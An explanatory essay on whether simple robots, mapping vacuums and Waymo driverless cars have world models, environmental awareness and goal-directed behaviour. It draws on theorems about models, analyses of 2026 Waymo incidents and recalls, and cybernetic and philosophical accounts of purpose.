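Rodney Brooks, whose layered robots avoided people without planning a path around them, came to think that robots could do much harder tasks without a model than most researchers believed. In 1991 he argued that the world is its own best model. *Brooks* (2003), a University at Buffalo summary of his theory, explains that a robot can use the world as its model by continually sensing it. Rodney Brooks wanted researchers to start with simple but complete machines, such as robotic insects, that could already cope with the real world.

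Brooks's claim was narrower than a rejection of all representation. *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical study that shares its title with Brooks's paper, quotes his later remark that people often criticized him for advocating no representation at all. In the passages it quotes, he objects to a particular kind of model, an objective one in which each thing in the world has its own entry that the machine tracks over time. Müller (2007), in *Is there a future for AI without representation?*, finds doing without a central representation promising for intelligent agents, though not for conscious ones.

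Brooks has a good point about chair legs, since a fresh sensor reading is more reliable than an old map when people keep moving the chairs. Even a vacuum that maps has a bumper to detect obstacles. But a robot can use the world as its model only while the relevant part is within range of its sensors. The dock in the hall is out of range, and the no-go zone exists only on the robot's map.

### The good regulator theorem

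Twenty years before Brooks's paper, the cyberneticians Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to prove that a model is unavoidable, in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. A regulator is anything that acts on a system to keep the outcome steady, as a thermostat does with a room. They concluded that the brain "must" model its environment, and that this was no longer in question.

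They measure success by entropy, which is a measure of how much the outcome varies:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same. A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy as low as possible, given fixed probabilities for the states of the system. The theorem says that the simplest optimal regulator responds to each state of the system with one particular action. In mathematical terms, there is a mapping from the system's states to the regulator's actions, and Conant and Ashby call a regulator with such a mapping a model of the system.

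The proof considers a regulator that sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same state. If the two actions lead to different outcomes, the regulator could choose the action with the likelier outcome more often. That would make the outcome even more likely and lower the entropy, so the regulator wasn't optimal. If the two actions lead to the same outcome, the regulator can drop one of them without changing the outcome. So the simplest optimal regulator has one action for each state.

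Conant and Ashby's theorem is much weaker than its title suggests. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that the mapping from the system's states to the regulator's actions may assign the same action to every state. A heater stuck on low counts as a model of a room if that setting happens to keep the temperature constant, although the heater would do the same thing in any other room. Conant and Ashby also admit that some optimal regulators are not models, and call them unnecessarily complex. And low entropy doesn't mean a good outcome, since a room that stays at exactly 5 °C scores as well as one that stays at 20 °C.

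Neither the vacuum nor the car clearly meets the theorem's conditions. A bump-and-turn vacuum turns at a random angle, so it has no single action for each state. With a fixed angle, it would have one, but it would contain no more information about the room. A driverless car might have one action for each complete situation, but nobody has shown that it makes its driving outcomes as constant as possible, and the probabilities of traffic situations are not fixed. Even if the car qualified, we would learn only that its actions depend on its situation in a regular way, which is close to what responsiveness already means.

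### Agents that can meet many goals

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved another theorem, which uses a stricter definition of a model. The term "world model" has no settled meaning. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use it for learned simulators and video generators, among other things. Richens and colleagues use it for a model that gives the approximate probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. A floor plan alone doesn't meet this definition, but a floor plan combined with a rule for how the robot moves across it would.

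The theorem makes assumptions about the world and about the agent:

- The world has finitely many states, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent has at least two possible actions, and their effects depend only on the current state and follow probabilities that never change.
- The agent observes the whole state of the world at every step.
- The agent takes a goal as input and chooses its actions accordingly, without randomness.
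- For every goal with up to n steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

A goal with several steps might be to reach the kitchen, then the hall, then the dock. Goals can also offer alternatives, such as fixing a faulty machine or fetching an engineer. If n is more than 1, anyone who can see which action the agent picks for each goal can work out every P with an error of at most

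√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The method is to give the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and see which one it pursues. In a simplified version, a vacuum has to make ten attempts to drive over a raised door sill, and it can aim to get across either more than eight times or eight times or fewer. Suppose it picks the first goal, but picks "nine times or fewer" when the dividing line moves from eight to nine. If it always picks the goal with the better chance, the person offering the choices can infer from them alone that the probability of getting across in one attempt is between about 0.84 and 0.93.

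Longer goals give better estimates. If the true probability is 0.9 and the agent's chance of success is at least 90% of the best possible, the formula allows an error of up to 0.45 for goals of two steps, 0.15 for ten and 0.04 for 101. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate results needs no such model. Nobody can work out anything about the probabilities from the choices of such an agent, even a perfect one.

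They tried a version of the method on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's last condition. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This suggests the result doesn't depend on agents being competent at everything, though the test world was tiny.

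The theorem doesn't support the idea that a bump-and-turn vacuum has a hidden model. The owner can't give the vacuum a series of destinations, so it isn't the kind of agent the theorem covers. A mapping vacuum accepts goals such as cleaning the kitchen and then the hall, but only a small range of them, and it doesn't observe the whole home at once. A driverless car comes closer because it accepts many more destinations. But a city isn't a fixed, fully visible world with a manageable list of states, and nobody has compared the car's success with the best possible for every goal up to a given length.

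The condition that an agent observes everything may matter less than the other conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the world, and to agents less general than those in the original theorem.

Engineers already put a map into the mapping vacuum, and the car's software explicitly tracks and predicts other road users. The theorem would be more informative about a machine whose controller had learned everything from examples and contained no recognisable map. If that machine could carry out long series of errands in a new order each time, this would be evidence that it had learned how its surroundings work.

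Brooks could accept much of this. His early robots did not have to meet arbitrary series of goals, and the theorem for agents with immediate goals supports his view. Richens and colleagues also say that their proof shows only that an agent's choices contain the information, not whether the agent uses it to plan. The definition at the start of this section does require the agent to use the information. A mapping vacuum meets it because its program looks up the dock's position when it plans the way back.

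### Models that an observer attributes

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, try to preserve Conant and Ashby's slogan by redefining "model". In their theory, an observer chooses what to treat as the agent and which states count as good. The agent is a good regulator if there are starting points from which it and its environment never leave the good states. They prove that an observer can then always interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment. These beliefs change consistently as new readings come in, and they imply that the goal is always met.

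We can work this out for the thermostat, which switches the heater on below 19.5 °C and off above 20.5 °C. Say it checks the temperature once a minute, and the room warms by 0.2 °C a minute when the heater is on and cools by the same amount when it is off. An observer who wants the room to stay between 19 and 21 °C can attribute two beliefs to the thermostat:

- when the heater is on, the room is between 19.3 and 20.5 °C;
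- when the heater is off, the room is between 19.5 and 20.7 °C.

If the thermostat starts with a true belief, its later beliefs are also true. After a minute of heating from anywhere in the first range, the room is between 19.5 and 20.7 °C. If it is above 20.5 °C, the thermostat turns the heater off and the second belief is true. Otherwise the heater stays on and the first belief is still true. Cooling works the same way in reverse. But the two ranges are nearly identical, so the beliefs contain very little information about the room.

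A doorstop is an even simpler case: it is a good regulator because it keeps a door open, but it has only one state, so the observer can attribute only one, unchanging belief to it. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and see no need to take it seriously. Their example at the other extreme is a detective who rules out suspects as the clues come in. Because models can be trivial, they reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always begin by building one. They also stress that the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the machine. Another observer might attribute different beliefs, but these would still have to fit how the machine and its surroundings behave.

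The theorem's conditions are easy to meet in an idealized description. It covers deterministic systems that change in discrete steps, so the vacuum's "random" numbers have to count as part of its state. A bump-and-turn vacuum then qualifies if its cliff sensors never fail and the good states are those in which it hasn't fallen down the stairs. A clean floor fits less well as the goal, because the definition requires staying within the good states and the floor starts out dirty. The car qualifies in a simplified description of traffic where it never collides with anything, but nobody can guarantee that on real streets.

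The bump-and-turn vacuum's beliefs would have almost as little content as the thermostat's. A mapping vacuum that keeps out of a no-go zone is closer to the detective. Its state includes a map and an estimate of its own position, so the belief an observer can attribute to it changes as it moves and becomes more precise when it recognises a wall.

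## What environmental awareness means in a driverless car

A mapping vacuum can work from a record of walls and furniture, most of which stay where they are, but a driverless car shares the road with people and vehicles that move from one second to the next. When the car comes up behind a double-parked van, it has to track the van's position and also treat the van as parked, since a van waiting at a red light calls for a different response. It also has to leave room for a door that may open.

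Environmental awareness means detecting what matters in the surroundings, keeping track of it and using it to guide action. Awareness in this sense doesn't require conscious experience. An internal model isn't enough, however, because a machine can store a lot of information about its surroundings and still miss what matters.

### Endsley's three levels

The best-known way to divide awareness into parts comes from aviation. In 1988 the engineer Mica Endsley described situation awareness, which *Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026) summarizes as perceiving the relevant features of the environment, interpreting their significance and anticipating how they may change. For example, a pilot might read 900 metres on the altimeter and see a ridge ahead (perception), realize that the ridge is higher than the aircraft (interpretation) and work out that the aircraft will reach it in two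 minutes (anticipation).

Endsley wrote about people, so we need plainer definitions of her terms to apply them to machines. We will say that a machine understands a reading if it combines the reading with other information, so that the same reading leads to different actions in different situations. It projects ahead if it calculates a future state of its surroundings and acts on the result before that state occurs.

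| Machine | Perceiving | Understanding | Projecting ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Measures the air temperature | Almost none; between the two thresholds, its action depends on whether the heater is already on | None |
| Bump-and-turn vacuum | Detects contact, drops and nearby walls | Very little; after a run of short distances between bumps, the next bump starts an escape routine | None |
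| Mapping vacuum | Measures distances; some models classify objects | Relates its readings to a floor plan with rooms and no-go zones | Plans its own route, usually with no forecast of what people or pets will do |
| Driverless car | Detects and classifies road users, signs and traffic lights | Relates them to lanes and traffic rules | Predicts where other road users will go and plans around them |

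A simple machine can reach a high level of awareness. Some heating controllers turn the heating off before the room reaches the target temperature, because they calculate that the radiators will go on warming it. This counts as projection by the definition above, even though these controllers can't detect whether anyone is in the room. The car differs mainly in that it can perceive, understand and predict many more kinds of thing.

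### Awareness as a profile

Meertens and colleagues want a way to assess artificial systems that doesn't depend on first settling whether any of them is conscious. (The European Innovation Council has funded robotics projects with a similar aim, in a programme called Awareness Inside.) They define awareness as a system's capability to process, store, retrieve and use information in the service of goal-directed action, and they suggest five provisional dimensions:

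- spatial awareness, which means using distances, directions and positions;
- temporal awareness, which means using duration, order and change;
- self-awareness, in the minimal sense of monitoring one's own physical state;
- metacognitive awareness, which means monitoring one's own processing, for example by estimating how reliable a classification is;
- agentive awareness, which means working out which actions the circumstances allow and adjusting them to what others do.

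This kind of assessment gives each machine a profile instead of a single score. Jones and Mass's vacuum has almost no spatial awareness, since it can't tell where it is in the room, but it has some self-awareness in the minimal sense, because it monitors the current in its brush motor and responds when the brush jams. A mapping vacuum has much more spatial awareness. The car needs all five dimensions of awareness, including the metacognitive one if it is to ask a person elsewhere for advice.

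More awareness doesn't always help. Meertens and colleagues describe an experiment by Lee and others with a swarm of robots handling boxes. The robots knew either the exact location of a box or only which quadrant it was in, and they could either only detect their own faults or also diagnose them. The swarm was not most efficient when the robots had the most information about both boxes and faults.

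Meertens and colleagues define an ability as reliable success across varied conditions that isn't due to coincidence. One smooth pass around a van is therefore weak evidence that a car understands parked vans, and one crash doesn't prove that it lacks the ability. Researchers would have to test the car with many vans, on many streets and in different kinds of weather. Meertens and colleagues leave the choice of tests and measurements to others, so we can't yet use their proposal to measure how aware any particular car is. They also include goals in their definition of awareness, so whether a thermostat has even a little awareness depends on whether keeping a room warm counts as goal-directed.

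### One moment in Waymo's software

Waymo explains its current design in two blog posts, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) and *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026). Both promote the company's own product, and neither reports how well the individual parts work, but they are detailed enough for a reader to follow one moment of driving from the sensors to the planned path. The December post mentions a rare scene in which a vehicle ahead is on fire but the lane past it is clear.

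1. The car's sensors measure the scene. Lidar, which times reflected laser pulses, gives its three-dimensional shape. Cameras pick up colours and the text on signs. Radar measures speeds and works through rain, fog and dust that would obscure the cameras.
2. A detailed stored map supplies what rarely changes, such as the layout of the lanes. This leaves the onboard computer free to concentrate on what is new.
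3. A program called the Sensor Fusion Encoder combines the sensor data over time. It produces a list of objects with descriptions, along with long strings of numbers (embeddings) that later stages can use but people can't easily read.
4. A vision-language model, which is a program trained on both images and text, works from the camera pictures. Waymo trained it using Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, so that it could draw on knowledge from outside driving. It can signal that the car should turn around or take another route because of the fire.
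5. The World Decoder takes in the results of both programs. It predicts what other road users will do and generates possible paths for the car.
6. A separate validation layer checks each path against physical limits and traffic laws, and it blocks any path that breaks them or risks a collision.

The burning vehicle shows why a driverless car needs more than perception. The lidar correctly measures an open lane, and a car that relied only on shapes and positions would drive through it. The validation layer might not prevent this either, because the car would hit nothing as it passed the fire and may break no law. To avoid the fire, the software has to classify it as a fire and connect fires with danger.

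The vision-language model makes that connection, but Waymo describes such models as too slow for real-time control and too weak at spatial reasoning to drive alone. The encoder handles anything that needs an immediate reaction. If a burning car is a hundred metres away, the slower model has time to contribute. The system is likely to have more trouble with a scene that needs both a quick reaction and an unusual interpretation.

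In a pure end-to-end design, one neural network turns raw camera images into steering commands, without these separate stages. Waymo objects that engineers can't easily find out how such a network reached a decision. Waymo trains its own model as a whole too, with corrections passing back through all its parts, but that model also produces a readable list of objects, which the validation layer and the engineers can use.

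This difference matters more for testing awareness than for having it. An end-to-end network might keep track of a cyclist behind a bus well, but its makers would have to infer this from the car's behaviour or the network's internal numbers. With an explicit list, they can check whether the cyclist was still on it. Waymo has a commercial interest in the argument, and neither post compares the safety of the two designs.

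Waymo uses "world model" for more than one thing. The December post applies the term to the Foundation Model, a large model that the company uses to derive its software for driving, simulation and grading the car's performance. The full-size versions are too big for a vehicle, so Waymo trains smaller ones to imitate them and runs one of these on board. The company also uses the name World Model for a system that generates scenes for simulated driving. A simulated flood can influence a real car through training, but only the on-board model can give the car information about the street it is on. The simulator therefore has no bearing on what the car is aware of at a given moment.

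### A flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. It slowed down and drove into the water, and the flood swept it into Salado Creek. Traffic Technology Today reports that it took four days to recover the car from downstream. Another empty Waymo had to be pulled out of high water in the same city on 4 April.

Waymo recalled the automated driving system, the hardware and software that drive the car, in 3,791 vehicles. It described the defect in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator. On faster roads, the car might detect a lane that was potentially impassable because of flooding and slow down without stopping. In its letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA wrote that the software "may allow the vehicle to slow and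 then drive into standing water".

The car perceived the water. If the filing is accurate, it also had some understanding of the water, because the software classed the flood as potentially impassable and the car slowed in response. It is less clear what went wrong after that, and Waymo left the field for the cause blank. The software may have underestimated the water's depth or failed to predict that the water would carry the car away.

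The car may also have been adequately aware of the flood and still made a bad choice. Suppose a planner estimates a 30% chance that the water is impassable. Stopping on a fast road risks a collision from behind, and the planner counts that risk as a loss of 5. If it counts driving into impassable water as a loss of 100, the expected loss from going on is 30, so the car should stop. If the programmers set that loss at only 10, the expected loss from going on is 3, so the car drives in, even though it has the same information about the flood. Nobody outside Waymo knows whether its software weighs the options like this, but a bad action doesn't by itself prove that the machine was unaware of the danger.

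Waymo's first remedy used weather-related controls and map changes to keep the cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. This narrowed the cars' operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and other conditions in which a driving system is meant to work, but did not improve their awareness. Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the recall in May.

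### An officer out of sight

The second failure concerns memory. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* recounts Waymo's filing for recall 26E087. On 8 May 2026, police officers were directing traffic by hand at an intersection, and one signalled a Waymo to stop. It stopped, but cross-traffic then briefly hid the officer from the car. The intersection appeared clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

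A crash report that Waymo sent to the regulator probably describes the same event, although the public version leaves out the day. The copy in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) places the crash in Austin, Texas, and gives the Waymo's speed as 8 mph. The other car had entered the intersection on an officer's signal. The Waymo slowed to yield, but the cars collided at their front corners. Nobody reported an injury, and both vehicles were towed.

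The two accounts support different conclusions about whether the Waymo responded to the officer. In the crash report, the car stops and then goes on after the cross-traffic clears, with no mention of an order to stop. A car that was only waiting for a gap would have behaved the same way. In the later account, the car stopped because of the officer. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* supports the later account with Waymo's statement that the car had followed an officer's directions before something blocked its view of the officer.

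If so, the car perceived the officer and understood the signal well enough to obey it. AutoSpies concludes that the car then "forgot" the instruction. The software may instead have kept a record of the instruction but treated the clear intersection as a sign that it no longer applied. Either way, the car failed to keep track, which is part of awareness.

A police officer's order to stop is harder to keep track of than a car hidden behind a bus. Software can estimate the hidden car's position from its last speed and direction, but the order has no position or speed. The order resembles a no-go zone on a vacuum's map because it stays in force when no sensor can detect it. But a no-go zone lasts until the owner deletes it, whereas an officer may cancel an order with another gesture or walk away. A car that discards the order too soon drives into cross-traffic, but it may block the road after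 the police have left if it never discards the order.

Human drivers can usually work this out because they know why the officer is there. Mack Hogan makes a similar point in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, a commentary for InsideEVs, where he argues that driving depends on people reading one another's intentions as well as on rules. He also asks what a robotaxi should do if it loses sight of the person directing traffic.

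Waymo's August post, published three months after the Austin crash, gives an officer's hand signals as an example of what its vision-language model helps the car interpret. Recognising a gesture in a picture doesn't ensure that the car will act on it correctly for the next half-minute. A good test of whether it does would repeat the scene with the officer hidden for two seconds, ten seconds and a minute, and with officers who come back, change their signal or leave. Waymo rolled out a software update between mid-September and 6 November, but the public accounts contain no explanation of what it changed.

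### A child between stopped cars

The third case depends on projecting ahead. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, has published a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

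The Waymo had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and was driving away empty. Five vehicles were queued at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and ran across the road between it and the large SUV ahead. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph. It braked but hit her near its right headlight, which means she had already crossed most of the car's width. By Waymo's account, the car had slowed to below 6 mph by then.

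The car evidently detected her and reacted. Braking from 17 to 6 mph takes about 0.7 seconds and 3.6 metres at a hard but realistic rate of 7 m/s². The dispute is about whether, in the seconds before she appeared, the car should have expected that the stopped vehicles might be hiding a child.

Expecting a hidden child is an unusual kind of projection because the software has no tracked object whose movement it can predict. The car would have to treat the gap between two vehicles as a place where somebody might run out, and drive slowly enough to stop in time. Its estimate of how likely that is depends on how it interprets the scene. Five vehicles at a stop sign are an ordinary queue on most streets, but outside a school at 8:30 some of them probably have children about to get out.

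If the Waymo had been going at 15 mph instead of 17 and had begun to brake at the same distance from the girl, it would probably have stopped just before reaching her. At a constant braking rate, the distance a car needs is proportional to the difference between the squares of its speeds before and after braking. The Waymo slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph, which gives a difference of 17² − 6² = 253. Braking from 15 mph to a standstill gives 15² = 225, so it would take 11% less distance.

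The speed limit within the school zone changes from 15 to 25 mph about 40 feet before the place where the car hit her. The car was going 17 mph and had crossed that line about two seconds earlier, so it was well below the limit that applied. The case against it therefore has to be that the danger continued past the point where the lower limit ended.

My calculation leaves out that a slower car would have been somewhere else when she ran out, and that she might have run into its side. Slowing to 15 mph beside every queue would also delay traffic on many streets with no children nearby. The Safety Board and the regulator have both opened investigations. The Board had not determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary account in March.

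### Crash rates compared with human drivers

These three cases are little evidence of how often the cars fail. Measuring that requires crash rates, and Waymo's own are favorable. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports company figures from around the end of 2025 of 80% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers, 91% fewer with serious injuries and 92% fewer involving pedestrians. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives a newer company figure, from September 2026, of 95% fewer serious crashes.

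Serious crashes are rare, so the percentages are less precise than they look. Suppose human drivers would have had 40 serious crashes over the distance Waymo's cars covered, and the cars had two, a reduction of 95%. With only two crashes, a standard 95% confidence interval for the expected number runs from about 0.2 to 7.2, which means a reduction of between 82% and 99%. Even an 82% reduction would be a large improvement if the estimate of 40 is right. That estimate has to reflect the same kinds of road, traffic and weather, and the choice of comparison can change the result considerably.

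A low crash rate is only indirect evidence of awareness. A driverless car doesn't get drunk or look at a phone, so it could have fewer crashes than people do even if it understood less of what was happening around it. Keeping the cars off roads that may flood also lowers the crash rate without improving their understanding of floods. And a driver can misread a scene many times without hitting anything.

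Human misunderstandings vary from driver to driver, but Waymo's cars share much of their software. Rivers notes that each of the two November recalls appears to cover the company's whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. If one car loses track of an officer's order, thousands of others would probably do the same in that situation. The crash rate can still stay low as long as the situation is rare.

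### Awareness and conscious experience

A car can be aware of a cyclist in the sense that it detects the cyclist, tracks where they are going and leaves them more room. This is separate from the question of whether the car has what philosophers call phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be the car.

The philosopher Ned Block distinguishes phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience, from access consciousness, which is the availability of information for reasoning and for guiding speech and action. The car may seem to have access consciousness, because its planner can use what its sensors detect. Meertens and colleagues still prefer the term "awareness". They argue that access consciousness means information is available to a subject, while their notion of awareness doesn't require the machine to have a unified point of view.

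The most systematic attempt to look for signs of consciousness in machines is Butlin, Long and colleagues' *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They took several scientific theories of consciousness and derived from them 14 "indicator properties" that researchers can check for in a system's design. Subconscious Mind's *Consciousness Indicators in AI Systems* describes a later version by 19 researchers, Butlin and Long among them, in the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. Two of the original 14 concern agency and embodiment, so they bear directly on robots:

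- A system meets the agency indicator if it learns from feedback and selects its outputs so as to pursue goals, especially if it responds flexibly when goals compete.
- It meets the embodiment indicator if it models how its outputs affect its later inputs, and uses this model in perception or control.

A bump-and-turn vacuum meets neither indicator, because it doesn't learn and has no model of how its movements will change its sensor readings. There is a modest case that a mapping vacuum meets the embodiment indicator, because it corrects for wheel slip by comparing its sensor readings with those it should get after a movement.

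The car has a better claim to both. Waymo trains its driving software in simulation with rewards and penalties, and the software has to combine safety with progress and comfort. But this learning happens before the software goes into the car, and it's debatable whether the indicator requires a system to learn while acting. The car also has to allow for its own motion when it calculates another vehicle's speed. Waymo doesn't publish enough detail to show how far its software models the effects of its own actions.

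Even clearly meeting both indicators would be weak evidence of consciousness. Butlin, Long and colleagues treat a system that meets more of the indicators as a better candidate for consciousness, but they don't claim that any one or two are sufficient. If a vacuum can meet the embodiment indicator by correcting for wheel slip, either the indicator needs a stricter interpretation or it is very weak evidence without the others.

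The method also depends on computational functionalism, the view that carrying out the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, which Butlin, Long and colleagues adopt as a working assumption. Block has challenged this view by suggesting that consciousness may need a biological basis below the level of computation, which he calls the meat condition. If he is right, a car could meet all 14 indicators without experiencing anything.

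## What makes behaviour goal-directed

People who watch the two machines also say that the vacuum was trying to get out from under the table and that the car was trying to get past the van. Both statements attribute a goal to the machine, but they need not imply that it wants anything. In a modest sense, behaviour is goal-directed if it varies with circumstances in ways that keep producing the same result.

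Even this modest sense is hard to apply. A marble in a bowl keeps returning to the same spot, but few people would say it has a goal. And a vacuum might keep producing some result other than the clean floor people bought it for.

### Purpose as feedback from a goal

The modern debate began with *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), in which the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow sought one definition of purpose for animals and machines. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the animal or machine reaches a definite relation in time or space to some other object or event. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the idea to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, which had to forecast where an enemy plane would be when a shell reached it.

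In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow argued that only some machines are purposeful. A roulette wheel is designed to move without purpose. A clock serves a purpose, but its hands do not move toward any final condition. A person can aim a gun at a target or fire it at random. A target-seeking torpedo is purposeful because pursuing the target is part of how it works.

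The torpedo works by negative feedback, meaning that the remaining error controls its actions so as to reduce that error. Suppose the noise of a ship comes from 10 degrees to the right of the torpedo's course. The rudder turns the torpedo to the right, the angle shrinks and the rudder straightens. If the ship changes course, the angle grows and the rudder moves again. A shell fired from a gun cannot correct its course in this way. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by such feedback. They considered a snake's strike at a frog purposeful but not teleological, because it is over too quickly for the snake to correct it on the way.

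Feedback can also make a machine miss its target. If the torpedo turns too far each time, it swings from side to side in growing arcs. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this to the movements of patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their lips. When Jones and Mass's vacuum turns beside a wall, it starts gently and tightens the turn only if needed, which probably helps keep it from swinging this way.

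Some purposeful behaviour involves prediction. A cat runs to where the mouse will be, and someone who throws a stone at a moving target has to predict the paths of both the target and the stone. By this classification, a wall-following vacuum makes no predictions, but a driverless car does, like the stone-thrower, when it forecasts a cyclist's path and its own.

### Taylor's and Scheffler's objections

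The philosopher Richard Taylor thought the definition of behaviour was far too broad. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he pointed out that if behaviour is any change in a thing relative to its surroundings, a still object "behaves" whenever other objects move around it. A parked van would be behaving as a cyclist rides past. The objection barely affects the account of purpose, because Rosenblueth and colleagues looked for purpose only in active behaviour, where the object itself supplies the energy.

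Taylor's doubts about how anyone identifies a machine's goal are more serious. A torpedo's run has many results, such as reaching a ship, using up fuel and making a noise. He suspected that we pick out the first as the goal because we know what people want torpedoes for. The definition allows this, since it requires only that the behaviour "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal.

In *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that their critic seemed to object to almost everything in their paper. The best answer to him was already in the original paper. A torpedo corrects its course when it stops heading for the ship, but it makes no corrections to ensure that it uses up its fuel. A machine's goal is the condition from which its error is measured, regardless of what anyone wants. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, cites a supporting example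 from the 1950 reply, in which someone could design a weapon that, contrary to their intention, is organised so that it kills innocent people. The weapon's goal in the feedback sense would then differ from the designer's.

Another philosopher, Israel Scheffler, raised a different problem, which is that the goal object may not exist. If a cat crouches at an empty mousehole, there is no mouse to send it signals or for it to reach any relation to. A mapping vacuum is in a similar situation if it drives back to where its charging dock used to be after its owner has sent the dock away for repair.

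An obvious reply is to define the goal by what the system would have done. If a mouse had come out, the cat would have chased it, and if the dock had been there, the vacuum would have driven onto it. But Scheffler noted that the cat would also have gone for a bowl of cream if one had appeared, and it wasn't crouching there for cream. The conditional can also be false when the goal is real. A toy might have kept the vacuum from reaching the dock, even though docking was its goal. Adding "unless something prevents it" makes the conditional empty, since anything at all would happen unless something prevented it. Tugby doubts that anyone will find a version free of such problems. He explores the reverse explanation, in which being directed at a goal is a real property of the system and makes the conditionals true.

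Another reply is that the goal is whatever the system represents as its goal. This works well for the mapping vacuum, because an engineer can find the dock's position in its memory and see that the program is planning a route there. Tugby objects that very simple goal-directed systems hardly have inner representations, and he is right about a machine like Walter's tortoise. His objection limits the reply as a general theory, but it doesn't justify ignoring a stored goal in a machine that has one.

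Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, explain failure as a lack of coordination among a creature's goals and its patterns of sensing and moving, each of which presupposes something about the others. This explanation doesn't rely on a missing object. In their main example, infants who have found a toy several times in one place mistakenly reach there again, even though they have just watched someone hide it elsewhere. On this view, the vacuum fails because its final docking manoeuvre presupposes that the drive across the hall has brought it in front of a dock.

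### Persistence, plasticity and a marble

Gerd Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel described goal-directed behaviour by two features that do not depend on signals from a goal object. Behaviour is plastic if it reaches the same result from different starting points or by different paths. It is persistent if the system compensates for disturbances, within limits, and still reaches that result. McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, contrast a thrown ball with a bacterium swimming towards food. A ball deflected by a gust of wind does not return to its original path, but the bacterium recovers from most deviations and keeps moving, on average, towards more food.

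A mapping vacuum on its way to the kitchen has both features. It can start in any room, and it goes around a suitcase left in the hall. The bump-and-turn robot under the table has them in a weaker form. It gets out from many positions and after many collisions, but only because it keeps moving in changing directions.

The marble has them as well. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, points out that it reaches the bottom of the bowl from any point on the side and returns there after a push. A pendulum in gusts of wind behaves the same way. Nagel saw the problem and required the disturbing and restoring factors to be independent, apart from the balance that the system itself brings about. His example was the governor of a steam engine, a pair of spinning arms that spread as the engine speeds up and so reduce the supply of steam. No law of nature ties the spread of the arms to the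 speed of the engine. If someone disconnects the governor, the arms can have any spread at any engine speed, so the two balance only because of how the engineers connected the parts.

Bedau replies that the marble meets this condition too. If someone smashes the bowl, the marble no longer rolls back when pushed, so the bowl's structure was bringing about the balance, just as the governor's structure was. He concludes that no purely descriptive condition is enough and that goals have something to do with value.

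The marble has no sensor whose signals change its movements, and this distinguishes it from goal-directed systems better than its energy supply does. The marble rolls back with energy from the push, whereas the vacuum returns to its route on battery power. Rosenblueth and colleagues called this the difference between passive and active behaviour. But they also classed a bird's soaring flight as passive, because the air supplies the energy, and a gull that uses its senses to glide down to a fish surely has a goal.

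McShea and Babcock instead attribute persistence to a large field that surrounds a goal-directed thing and guides it back wherever it strays, as the sound around a ship guides a torpedo. A dock's infrared signal could guide a map-less vacuum within range in the same way. They extend the idea to driverless cars, which they say find their destinations by microwave fields from cell towers. This seems wrong, or at least incomplete, because a car with its destination, a map and working sensors on board could keep to its route where there is no signal.

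### Powers's test for a controlled variable

William Powers, who applied control engineering to psychology, proposed an experiment to find out what a system is controlling. A controlled variable is a quantity that a system holds steady by acting against disturbances. Marken, in *The Study of Living Control Systems*, gives the example of Romeo, who controls his distance from Juliet. If she moves, he moves too, to keep the distance as he wants it.

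Powers's main claim was that purposive systems control what they sense, and that their other effects are side effects. Powers (1978) tested this in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* with people who watched four short bars of light on a screen. A computer moved each bar up and down at random, independently of the others. The subject had one handle, which moved bars 1 and 3 one way and bars 2 and 4 the other. Powers asked the subject to choose any bar and hold it still.

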